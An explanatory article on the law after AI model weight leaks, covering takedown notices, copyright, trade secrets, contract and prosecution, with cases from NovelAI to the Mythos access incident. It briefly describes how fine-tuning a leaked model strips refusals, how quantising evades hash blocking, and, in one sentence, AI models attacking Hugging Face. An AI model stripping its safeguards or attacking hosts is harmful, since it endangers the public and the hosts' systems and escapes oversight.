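# Legal remedies after an AI model leak: removing hosted weights, platform liability and prosecution for security failures

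## What a model leak is and who can act on it

A model leak is the release of an AI model's weights to people the developer has not authorised to have them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Developers store them as computer files, and anyone who has those files can run the model without the developer. Weights have leaked through break-ins, customers who ignored their terms, and mistakes. The legal questions became more pressing once developers began to restrict access to models they considered dangerous, such as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations in April 2026.

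After a leak, the developer can try to have copies removed, and can sue. Governments can prosecute the people who took or spread the files and penalise a company that failed to guard them. Lawmakers wrote most of these remedies before the technology existed, with pirated films and stolen blueprints in mind.

### Why a copy cannot be recalled

A stored AI model is a small set of files. Nearly all of the data is weights, and the rest describes how to arrange them and how to turn text into numbers. To produce a reply, a program converts the user's words into numbers, multiplies these by the weights layer after layer, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. None of these steps requires the developer's permission or a connection to its servers.

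Free software can run models of most common designs. A thief who took the weights of an unusual, private design would also have to obtain or reconstruct the developer's code before they could run the model.

Leaked weights can be copied quickly. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Quantisation rounds every weight to fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper machines. At four bits per weight, the same model takes up about 35 gigabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer in about five minutes. The largest commercial models are many times bigger and only run on a server full of specialised chips, but such servers can be rented by the hour.

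Whoever has the files can also change the model. Developers train models to refuse some requests and run further filters on their own servers. A leaked copy keeps the trained refusals but not the filters, and fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on new examples, can remove most of the refusals at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can suspend an account, repair a weakness or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's computer.

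Every download makes another complete copy, and nobody holds a full list of who has one. Hosts, which are services such as Hugging Face or GitHub that store users' files and serve them to the public, may keep logs, but file-sharing networks have no central operator to do so. Hosts can block a known file by its fingerprint, a short number computed from the file's contents, but quantising or fine-tuning the model changes the fingerprint. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of how the US government would cope with AI emergencies, warned that a leak or theft of a powerful model's weights could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond. The remedies probably do most good in the first hours, while copies are few, but the developer may not yet know about the leak.

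### Five events that differ in law

Who can act on a leak depends on how it happened, because that determines who broke which rule. The developer's legal position differs between theft by an outsider, theft by an insider, breach by a licensed recipient, accidental publication, and unauthorised use of a model whose files never moved.

In an **outside theft**, someone with no right of entry breaks into the developer's systems and copies the files. Most countries punish the break-in itself, whatever the files contain, so a prosecutor can bring a case without first settling what kind of property weights are. In October 2022, for example, an intruder got into the code repositories of NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-generated stories and images. The company's source code and image model were soon circulating on file-sharing networks.

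Eight weeks later, NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, was still trying to get copies removed. Its notice to GitHub, dated 30 November, listed one repository and 23 forks, which are copies that other users make under their own accounts (Anlatan, 2022). Anlatan wrote that it had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before. The repository held some copied server code, and its introductory file linked to the leaked software. Removing the repository would therefore have removed the links, but the software they led to might have stayed available.

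**Insider theft.** An employee or contractor who copies files they are allowed to access for work has not broken into a system, which can weaken a hacking charge. The case then relies on the employment contract and on trade secret law, which protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Unlike with an outsider, the developer probably knows who took the files and has records of what that person opened.

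**Breach by a licensed recipient.** Developers sometimes give a model's files to customers, testers or researchers, and a recipient passes them on, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. The recipient has broken a contract, but people who later download the files never signed it, so the developer needs some other legal right to act against them.

The French company Mistral faced this situation in January 2024 and chose to do almost nothing. On or about 28 January, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. Testers found the model surprisingly good, and on one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which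 Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2. By then, another user had published an unquantised conversion with a different fingerprint from the original upload.

Mensch left a comment on the upload page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". Mistral appeared to have no plans to have the files removed, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Leaving them up was reasonable for Mistral, which gives away many of its models, had moved on from this one, and got good advertising from the leak. It would make little sense for a company that had withheld a model as dangerous. A developer that leaves a public copy alone will also find it hard to argue later that the contents are secret.

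**Accidental publication.** In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2 as open source, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed the company's required "toxicity testing", a check for abusive output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the model before it was deleted and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, where it spread too widely to be realistically removed.

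Microsoft's legal position was weaker than NovelAI's because nobody had broken in. Its own researchers had offered the files to the public, and a downloader could argue that the permission outlasted the deletion. An owner who releases files by accident and without an open licence is better placed, since the public then has access but no permission. This happened with code rather than weights when Anthropic included the source code of its programming tool Claude Code in a routine update, as Axios reported in *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

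**Unauthorised use** means running a model without permission and without obtaining its files. It is not a leak in the sense used above, although headlines often call it one. A clear example involves Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had described as exceptionally able at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report, a small group in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group worked out where the model was by combining that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company.

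The group used Mythos regularly afterwards, though reportedly not for hacking, and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's environment.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports no copying of files, despite its headline. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security quoted in the article, thought that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access, which is a reasonable estimate. His claim that China must already have got in too is a guess.

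The difference matters because the model was still on machines that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Cancelling a credential ends this kind of intrusion in minutes, but no takedown notice or court order can cut off access to a leaked file as effectively.

Distillation is harder to classify. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as capturing a model's outputs and using them to train a different model. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA warned that Chinese companies were doing this to American models on a large scale. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), six companies targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The distilling company computes the new model's weights itself, so although the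 original developer loses some of its advantage, there is no stolen file for a host to remove.

### Later in 2026

No leak of a leading developer's weights appears to have been confirmed between the Mythos incident and early December 2026. This does not rule out theft, because an intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret and no reason to upload it.

One intrusion came fairly close to a model leak. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a Washington Post account of Cathedral, a security start-up whose founders had worked for DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office. Cathedral ran AI agents against Anthropic under the company's bug bounty programme, a standing invitation to look for weaknesses within set rules. The agents attacked Anthropic's own software directly for several days and failed. They then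 turned to third-party business software and found a way in within 12 hours, reaching meeting notes, salary details and internal chat about advanced models.

Anthropic said that the researchers did not reach model weights, that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of not fully following the programme's rules, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. The dispute matters legally because the rules of such a programme determine whether a tester is authorised or an intruder.

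In December, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that placed both companies at or just below level 3 on the research institute RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a state. If the report is right, the most likely thieves of a frontier model are state hackers, whom American courts can do the least about.

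### The parties and their remedies

The developer trained the model and usually claims the rights in it. The leaker is whoever first takes or releases the files without authority. An uploader places a copy where others can get it and need not be the leaker. For example, the GitHub user in Anlatan's notice may have had nothing to do with the break-in. Each further copy on another account, service or network is a mirror. The host stores and serves the copies, generally without knowing what they are until someone complains. A host can also be a victim; *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Downloaders range from curious individuals to rival companies, and most stay anonymous. The government can act as prosecutor, regulator and export authority.

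These parties can face three sorts of liability:

- **Civil liability** is liability to another party, who sues for money or for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, which the court can enforce by punishing contempt. The claimant normally has to show that its case is more likely true than not.
- **Criminal liability** is liability to punishment by the state, including prison. Prosecutors must prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt, and for most of the offences relevant to a leak they must also prove what the defendant knew or intended.
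- **Regulatory liability** is liability to an agency that supervises some activity and can impose fines, orders or licence conditions. The agency often need not show that anyone meant harm.

The same leak can lead to civil, criminal and regulatory action. If a contractor copies a model without permission, the developer can sue the contractor, prosecutors can charge the contractor, and a regulator can ask the developer why the contractor was able to copy it.

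Some remedies are much faster than others. The times below are rough and assume that the relevant court or agency can reach the target.

| Remedy | What it aims at | Who can start it | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown notice (a formal request to a host, usually under section 512 of US copyright law) | Copies at the addresses listed | Copyright owner or its agent | Hours to days, sometimes longer |
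| Removal under the host's own rules | Copies on that host | The host, often after a complaint | Hours to days |
| Injunction | Leaker, uploader or known holder; sometimes a host | Developer, through a court | Days for an emergency order; months or years for a final one |
| Suit for damages | Leaker, uploader or a company that used the files | Developer | Years |
| Criminal prosecution | People who took the files or knowingly spread them | Prosecutors, often after the developer reports the theft | Sometimes days to an arrest; months or years to a verdict |
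| Export restriction | Further transfers abroad or to foreign nationals | US Commerce Department | Days or weeks if officials use a letter to a named company; penalties take years |
| Penalty for poor security | The developer, and occasionally its executives | Regulator or state attorney general | Months to years |

Getting leaked files removed is quicker than taking legal action against the people responsible. A developer that wants to do both should ask the host to preserve its logs in the same message that requests removal, because a host that deletes an account may also delete the records that would identify the uploader.

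Acting quickly can also draw attention to a leak. GitHub publishes the notices it receives, including the addresses in them, so anyone could read in Anlatan's complaint that the files were genuine and find 24 places where people had pointed to them.

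## Which legal right covers model weights

To stop people copying leaked weights, a developer must identify a right that the copying infringes. The candidates are copyright, the European database right, trade secret law and contract. Copyright would be the most useful because it binds people who never dealt with the developer, but weights may not qualify for it. Trade secret law fits weights much better, but the leak can end the protection.

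### Copyright

Copyright protects original works, and effort alone does not make a work original. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court refused to protect the listings in a telephone directory because listing every subscriber alphabetically took no creativity. A developer therefore cannot establish copyright in model weights by proving that training cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

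The author must also be human. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture and named a machine as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and the courts upheld the refusal. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in March 2026. Thaler had told the Office that no person contributed to the picture, so the case did not settle how much a person has to contribute, which is the question that matters for weights.

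Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights are unprotectable in most cases. They start from the Copyright Office's 2023 guidance, under which a person must have had "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its traditional elements of authorship. The Office compared someone who prompts an AI system to a client who tells a commissioned artist what to depict but leaves the artist to decide how. Henderson and Lemley think training is much the same. Engineers choose the data and the method, but nobody decides that a particular weight should be 0.1 rather than 1.2. An algorithm starts from random numbers and adjusts billions of them until the predictions improve.

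A developer could reply that weights are a computer program. US law defines a program as instructions used in a computer to bring about a certain result, and weights arguably meet that definition. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a federal appeals court protected object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs, even though people can't read it. Someone who downloads a leaked model also copies the whole file exactly, whereas defendants who win software cases have usually copied only a functional part, such as an interface.

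Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is translated from something a programmer wrote, while weights have no such human-written source. They add that the Copyright Act excludes from protection any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", which fairly describes numbers that convert inputs into outputs. Their answer seems right for most of a model's weights.

A developer could also argue that weights are a compilation, which copyright protects if someone chose or arranged the contents creatively. Most developers scrape as much of the internet as they can and filter it automatically, so there may be little creative choice to protect. Even where there is, copyright would protect the dataset, whose selection or arrangement is hard to find in the finished weights. The argument is a bit stronger for a model fine-tuned on a small set of examples that employees wrote or picked by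 hand.

A developer could also train a model to memorise text that the developer owns, then claim that copying the weights copies the text. Henderson and Lemley call this technically dubious and doubt that any developer would try it, because authors and publishers suing AI companies make the same argument about their own works.

No American court appears to have decided whether weights have copyright. If one did, the developer would probably lose.

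Some other countries offer more protection. British law protects certain computer-generated works that have no human author and gives the rights to whoever made the necessary arrangements, although the government has consulted on abolishing this rule. In China, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court held in 2025 that copying the structure and parameters of a rival's model was unfair competition. That case concerned two companies with competing photo effects, so it may not help against a hobbyist who shares files for free.

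Copyright is a much safer basis for a claim over the code that comes with a model than over the weights. The NovelAI leak included source code that people had written, and a copyright owner can demand the removal of any copy of it. But a user can delete the code and repost only the weights, which will usually run on other software.

Even a doubtful copyright in model weights can be useful, because a developer can send a takedown notice without registering the work. To sue, an American developer normally has to apply for registration first, and the application would force the Copyright Office to consider who the author of the weights is. After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to repositories hosting it. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up as copies multiplied and uploaders began to contest the notices. No judge ruled on whether Meta had a copyright to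 enforce.

### The European database right

The European Union gives the maker of a database a separate 15-year right that requires a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents, but no creativity. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) suggests that weights could qualify as a database because they are a collection of independently retrievable numbers. This right would appeal to developers because they can prove their investment.

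The EU database right probably does not cover model weights. The Database Directive requires the items in a database to be independent, so that each keeps its value when separated from the rest, and a single weight is useless outside its model. The EU's Court of Justice also held in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004) that only spending on finding and checking existing data counts toward the investment the right requires. Training creates the weights, so its cost probably does not count.

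The right belongs only to people and companies established in the EU, so most leading developers could not use it. Mistral could try, but an American parent company could not.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law avoids the argument about authorship. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, owners can sue in US federal court, and nearly every state has a similar law of its own. The federal definition covers technical and business information of all kinds, including formulas, programs and codes, however the owner stores it. The information has to meet two conditions:

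- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has economic value because other people, who could profit from it, do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

A frontier model's weights easily meet the value condition, because rivals would pay a great deal for them and producing an equivalent set means repeating the training. Selling access to the model does not disclose the weights, because customers see only its replies. But reverse engineering is a proper means of acquiring a trade secret. According to Henderson and Lemley, researchers have worked out the exact values of certain layers of a closed model by querying it. A developer has no trade secret claim against someone who recovers weights that way, though it may have one for breach of its terms of use.

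Trade secret law requires owners to take reasonable security measures, not perfect ones. In *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant and took pictures that could reveal a secret process. A federal appeals court ruled against them and said DuPont did not have to put a roof over the site during construction. In *Rockwell v. DEV Industries* (1991), Rockwell had lent drawings of printing-press parts to outside suppliers and had not got all of them back. Another federal appeals court still sent the case to trial, reasoning that precautions cost money and that a jury should decide whether Rockwell had taken enough.

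These cases should help a developer whose security cannot keep out state hackers. A court would look at ordinary precautions: who could read the files, whether the developer encrypted them and logged copying, whether staff and contractors signed confidentiality agreements, and whether the developer enforced its own rules. Shared passwords would weaken the claim more than a sophisticated break-in would. So would giving the files to hundreds of outside researchers under a licence that restricts how they use the model but doesn't describe it as confidential.

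Information stops being a trade secret once it is generally known, even if a thief made it public. A trade secret claim over leaked weights should therefore fail once anyone can readily download them, even though nobody "knows" 70 billion numbers in the usual sense.

A trade secret may survive a leak that the owner catches early. In *DVD CCA v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court accepted that an obscure or brief posting might leave a secret intact. Model weights might therefore stay protected if only a dozen people found the repository before the host removed it, but almost certainly not if thousands had followed a working link on 4chan.

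The original thief can still be sued after the weights become public, because the theft happened while they were secret. A court can award damages for the loss of the secret and add up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious, but few leakers could pay damages equal to the value of a frontier model.

People other than the thief are liable if they acquired, used or disclosed the trade secret when they knew, or had reason to know, that it came from someone who had obtained it improperly. An AI company that bought the files from the thief before the public leak could not use the later publication as a defense. In many states, a court can also bar the company from using the secret for a period after it becomes public, to remove the company's head start.

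People who download the files later are much harder to hold liable. They may know that somebody stole the model, but by then it may no longer be a secret. A federal court in Virginia considered this question in 1995, when the Church of Scientology sued over internal texts that a former member had put online. The judge held that the original poster might be liable but that a person who merely downloads a secret from the internet is not.

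A developer that published its weights by accident can also use federal law against recipients who learn that the weights are a secret before they have materially changed their position, for example by building a product on them. The developer should therefore write quickly to every recipient it can identify. Once recipients learn from the letter that the weights are a secret, later use is unlawful, provided that the files have not become public in the meantime.

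The EU's Trade Secrets Directive similarly makes someone liable for obtaining, using or disclosing a secret if they knew or should have known that it came from an unlawful source. The US definition of a trade secret also applies in criminal cases, so evidence of good security helps prosecutors as well as the developer.

### Contract

Breach of contract is the simplest claim against a customer, tester or researcher who passed the files on. The developer has to prove that the recipient agreed to the terms and broke them, but not that the weights are anyone's property.

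Under the American doctrine of preemption, federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. If copyright does not protect weights, a recipient could argue that preemption makes a contractual ban on copying them unenforceable. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court rejected this kind of argument because a contract binds only the parties to it, and many courts have followed that decision. Henderson and Lemley warn that this trend has begun to reverse, and name the Second, Sixth and perhaps Ninth Circuits as risky for developers. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where many AI companies are based.

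A promise to keep files confidential is safer than just a promise not to copy them, because breaking a confidence is a different legal wrong from copying. A well-drafted agreement would include both promises and require the recipient to delete the files on request and help trace a leak.

The developer still has to prove which recipient was responsible. Mistral had watermarked the copy that leaked as miqu-1-70b, and a different mark in each customer's copy can identify the source. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes watermarks and behavioural fingerprints that help an owner show where an image model came from. Such evidence supports any legal claim over a leak, but the developer still needs a legal right on which to base the claim.

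A contract does not bind strangers who later download the model, even if a licence file accompanies the weights, because they never had to accept its terms. Open-source licences avoid this problem by relying on copyright, since a user who ignores the conditions has no permission to copy and therefore infringes. If copyright does not cover the weights, users do not need the licence's permission to copy them, so ignoring its conditions is not infringement. Henderson and Lemley add that people regularly repost models with the licence changed or missing.

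A third party who encouraged a customer to break the agreement might be liable for interfering with it, but the developer would need evidence of that encouragement beyond the fact that the third party downloaded the leaked weights.

### Claims by people whose works are in the model

Songwriters, publishers and picture agencies have brought a different kind of claim, arguing that weights contain copies of the works used in training. If that is right, someone other than the developer might be able to have a leaked model removed.

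The claim depends on memorisation, meaning that a model has kept enough of a work to reproduce it. Franceschelli and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 on a famous nonsense sentence by the linguist Noam Chomsky, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given the first two words, the model assigned each of the remaining words a probability above 0.9. A model that had learned only how English works would be very unlikely to assign such high probabilities to the words of a nonsense sentence.

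No model can memorise all its training data, though. By the same paper's figures, Llama 3's training data took up more than 200 times as many bits as its weights, so claimants have to prove memorisation work by work.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers. The ruling, which covered nine songs, held that copyright law permits neither storing protected lyrics in a model's parameters nor reproducing them in its output, according to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*. OpenAI's appeal was pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

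GEMA's second case was against Suno, an American music generator. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics of six songs, with the title and a musical style, and Suno returned recognisable versions of the tunes. Suno objected that its model was too small to store its training data. Munich Regional Court I replied that only these six songs mattered. Its *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* compared the model to an MP3 file, which is still a copy even though it also discards much of the original recording. The court also refused to apply the EU exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis, because the copies in the model outlast the analysis.

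The court ordered Suno not to reproduce the songs in Germany by storing them in the model, and each breach carries a fine of up to €250,000. GEMA can enforce that part of the order before any appeal ends if it provides €150,000 as security. RAUE, GEMA's law firm, said the judgment was not yet final, and there appears to have been no appeal ruling by early December.

In Britain, by contrast, the High Court in November 2025 rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy but found that this model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*. During the trial, Getty had dropped its main claim, which concerned training, because it had no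 evidence that the training took place in Britain.

Getty got permission to appeal. Tobitt (2025) reported Getty's argument that a model can be an "infringing copy" even if it contains no actual copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing due in November 2026. No judgment appears to have been published by early December.

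The Munich court found the songs in the model, while the London court found no photographs in the model before it, so the rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest. British law may therefore still allow a claim against a model that has memorised copyrighted works.

The Hungarian case *Like Company v. Google* could have settled the matter for the EU but probably won't. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treated the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. The Court of Justice does not have to follow such opinions, though it often does. In the United States, the Copyright Office said in a May 2025 report that weights can be copies if they retain substantial protected expression from a work.

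Outsiders whose works a model has memorised may therefore be able to demand its removal, at least in Germany. In the Suno case, the infringement included storing the model on German servers, and the court considered it irrelevant whether extracting the song required full access to the parameters. The same reasoning should apply to a leaked model on a German host. Infringement might be easier to prove than usual, because anyone with the files can run the model and look for memorised works.

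A copyright claim over memorised works is a poor tool for containing a dangerous model. Only someone with rights in a memorised work can bring the claim, so a government or safety organisation would have to find a publisher or songwriter willing to sue. The Suno order names two versions of one company's model. A claimant facing a quantised or fine-tuned mirror might have to test whether it still contains the memorised passages, since the changes could have damaged them. Rights holders mostly want licence fees, so they have little reason to sue an anonymous uploader who won't pay any.

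The developer has good reason not to encourage such a claim, because if a leaked copy infringes a songwriter's rights, the original on the developer's own servers probably does too.

### Comparing the grounds

A developer can rely on several grounds at once, and usually should. Within hours, it can send takedown notices based on copyright in the code, and also in the weights if it honestly believes they are protected. It can also warn known holders in writing that what they have is a trade secret. If it can identify the leaker, contract and trade secret claims are the firmest basis for a lawsuit.

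A company whose weights have leaked should be consistent in how it describes them. If it claims in a letter to a host that the weights contain protected expression, it can expect a publisher that sues it over training data to use the letter against it.

The speeds below are rough estimates.

| Ground | Strength for leaked weights | Speed | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the weights | Weak and undecided in the US | Hours to days if a host accepts a notice; years if someone contests it in court | Anyone who copies or shares them, if the right exists |
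| Copyright in accompanying code | Strong | Hours to days by notice | Anyone who copies the code, but not people who share only the weights |
| EU database right | Weak, and unavailable to most American developers | Months or years, since a court would have to accept a new argument | Anyone who extracts or shares the contents in the EU, if the right exists |
| Trade secret, before wide publication | Strong if security was reasonable | Days for an emergency court order | The leaker, and recipients who knew or should have known |
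| Trade secret, after wide publication | Strong against the leaker; weak against later downloaders | Months or years | The leaker, and companies that took the files earlier |
| Contract | Strong if the developer can prove who leaked | Days for an emergency order; months or years for damages | The recipient who agreed to the terms |
| Copyright in memorised works | Good in Germany for proven works, subject to appeals; uncertain elsewhere | Months or years; faster if a host removes files on request | Whoever stores the model where the law treats it as a copy, including the developer |

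## Having hosted copies removed by notice

A takedown notice is usually the quickest way to get leaked files off a public website, because it can be sent by email or web form and does not need a judge's approval. Section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, protects a host from damages for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes material that a copyright owner complains about and meets certain other conditions. Most hosts therefore remove the material first and leave the two sides to settle the dispute. GitHub tells its users that it exercises little discretion beyond checking that a notice meets the minimum requirements.

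Removal by notice suits a developer whose copyright in the weights is doubtful, since nobody examines the claim at the start. But the uploader can demand that the files be restored, and a developer that knowingly makes a false claim can be sued.

### Recording the evidence and identifying the files

The developer should record the page for each copy before sending a notice, because the page will disappear once the host acts. The record should include the full address, the account name, the time, the file names and sizes, and anything the uploader wrote about where the files came from. Someone who could testify later should make it. Public web archives are a bad place to keep these records because they would publish the link again.

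Staff then have to confirm that the files are the developer's, usually by checking each file's hash, a kind of fingerprint. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and two different files practically never produce the same ones. A developer that keeps a list of hashes for its own weight files can recognise an exact copy in seconds. Hugging Face displays the SHA-256 hash of large files, so staff often don't need to download them.

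If the hash doesn't match, somebody has to open the file, preferably on an isolated machine. After the Claude Code leak of March 2026, criminals uploaded password-stealing software disguised as the leaked code, according to the OECD's *Claude Code Source Leak Exploited to Spread Credential-Stealing Malware* (2026). Hosts remove malware under their own rules, so removing a fake copy doesn't require a copyright notice.

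GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* recommends contacting the user before submitting a notice. This is polite in an ordinary dispute, but it is a mistake after a leak because it gives the uploader time to copy the files elsewhere.

### What the notice must contain

The sender addresses the notice to the agent whom the host has registered with the Copyright Office. It must include, at least in substance:

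1. the signature of someone authorised to act for the copyright owner;
2. the copyrighted work;
3. the infringing material, with enough information for the host to find it;
4. the sender's contact details;
5. a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner, its agent nor the law authorises the use;
6. a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender is authorised to act for the owner.

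Naming the copyrighted work is the difficult part of a takedown notice for leaked weights. The developer can name its code or documentation only if that material is hosted at the address listed in the notice. Otherwise, the developer has to claim copyright in the weights or find another ground for removal.

A notice must also include the location of the copies, because a host can't act on a request to remove "all copies" of a model without addresses. If a notice identifies the work, the location and the sender but omits one of the formal statements, the host must promptly contact the sender or otherwise help to fix it. If the host does neither, a court can consider the faulty notice when deciding what the host knew. A notice missing any one of those three details doesn't count as evidence of the host's knowledge.

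Anthropic (2025), for example, sent GitHub a takedown notice over an earlier copy of Claude Code. A user had extracted the program's code from the official package, removed the login requirement and published the result. Anthropic quoted the user's introduction, in which the user described doing this, and listed the addresses of 11 further copies. This was Anthropic's second attempt, because GitHub had asked for changes to the first. GitHub's form also requires the sender to swear that the entire notice is accurate, which is more than the statute requires.

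GitHub publishes the takedown notices it receives and links to them from where the removed content used to be. It removes personal information from notices automatically but redacts other details only on request, so a developer who sends a notice about leaked weights should ask GitHub to redact the weights' web addresses.

### Removal, counter-notice and restoration

The statute requires hosts to act "expeditiously" but sets no deadline. GitHub's speed depends on how much of a repository the complaint covers. GitHub cannot disable single files, so if the complaint covers only part of a repository, it gives the user about one business day to delete that part. If the user misses the deadline, GitHub disables the whole repository, but the user can ask to have it restored for about one more business day to make the deletion. If the complaint covers the entire repository, GitHub skips these steps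 and disables it. A developer facing a leak should therefore claim the whole repository wherever it honestly can.

The host must tell the uploader about the removal, or it loses its protection against a claim by the uploader. The uploader can respond with a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that they believe in good faith the host removed the material through mistake or misidentification. The uploader must also give a name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. The host then forwards the counter-notice to the developer. A thief is unlikely to send one, but an enthusiast who believes that nobody can own copyright in weights might, as some did after LLaMA leaked.

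Once the host receives a valid counter-notice, it must restore the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the developer first notifies the host that it has sued to stop the infringement. This schedule is tight for an American developer because, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019), the Copyright Office must normally have acted on an application for registration before the owner can sue. The Office offers expedited handling for an extra fee and aims to finish within five business days. If it refuses to register the weights, the developer can still sue, but with an official opinion against it.

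A host that believes the files are stolen can decline to restore them and accept a small legal risk. Restoring them is a condition of the host's immunity from a claim by the uploader, but most hosts' terms already let them remove anything they like.

The statute also lets a developer seek an uploader's identity without a judge's approval. If the developer submits a copy of the notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn declaration, the clerk of a federal court must order the host to disclose whatever it has that identifies the alleged infringer. The developer must swear that it will use the information only to protect rights under copyright law, so it should think carefully before using it to build a trade secret case. The host may also have nothing more than a throwaway email address.

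### Penalties for false notices

Under section 512(f), anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice is liable for the damage it causes, including legal fees. The first company a court held liable under this rule was trying to contain a leak.

Diebold made electronic voting machines. In 2003 its email archive leaked, including messages in which employees admitted to problems with the machines, according to EFF's *Online Policy Group v. Diebold, Inc.* Two students at Swarthmore College posted the archive, and the news site IndyMedia linked to it. Diebold sent the internet providers involved dozens of letters claiming copyright. It never sued the people who posted the emails. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Court Holds Diebold Liable for Misleading DMCA Takedown Notices* (2004) recounts that the students and IndyMedia's provider sued Diebold.

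In September 2004 a federal court in California ruled that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented that people were infringing its copyright by posting emails about faults in its voting machines. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that helped to bring the case, reported the ruling in *Voting Machine Company Liable for Damages, Costs in Landmark Ruling*. The court found that publishing the emails was so clearly fair use, which is copying the law permits without the owner's consent, that no reasonable copyright owner could have thought otherwise. Diebold later agreed to pay $125,000.

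Someone who uploads a complete leaked model so that others can run it has a much weaker fair use argument than someone who posted the emails, which informed voters. This difference helps the developer. Later decisions of the federal appeals court for the same region also made section 512(f) harder to use. They held that a sender is liable only if it did not actually believe its own claim, though it must still have considered fair use.

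A developer that honestly but mistakenly believes its weights have copyright should therefore not be liable. Proof that it didn't believe the claim would hurt its case, such as a message in which an executive says that the weights have no copyright but that a notice will get them down faster. The danger of the model would be no defence, since section 512 has no exception for false copyright claims made in a good cause.

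### GitHub's fork rule and the LLaMA leak

Many leaked files spread on GitHub when users fork, or copy, a repository. GitHub used to disable all the forks automatically when it disabled the original. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* explains that the company stopped doing this because forks often differ from the original in important ways. Copyright owners now have to check and list each fork.

There are two exceptions. If the sender lists every existing fork while users are still making more, GitHub will also disable new ones that appear before it processes the notice. It did this with Anthropic's 2025 notice, when the network had grown to 15 repositories by the time of processing. GitHub may also disable an entire network of more than 100 repositories if the sender swears that they have reviewed a representative number of forks and believe that all or most infringe as much as the original.

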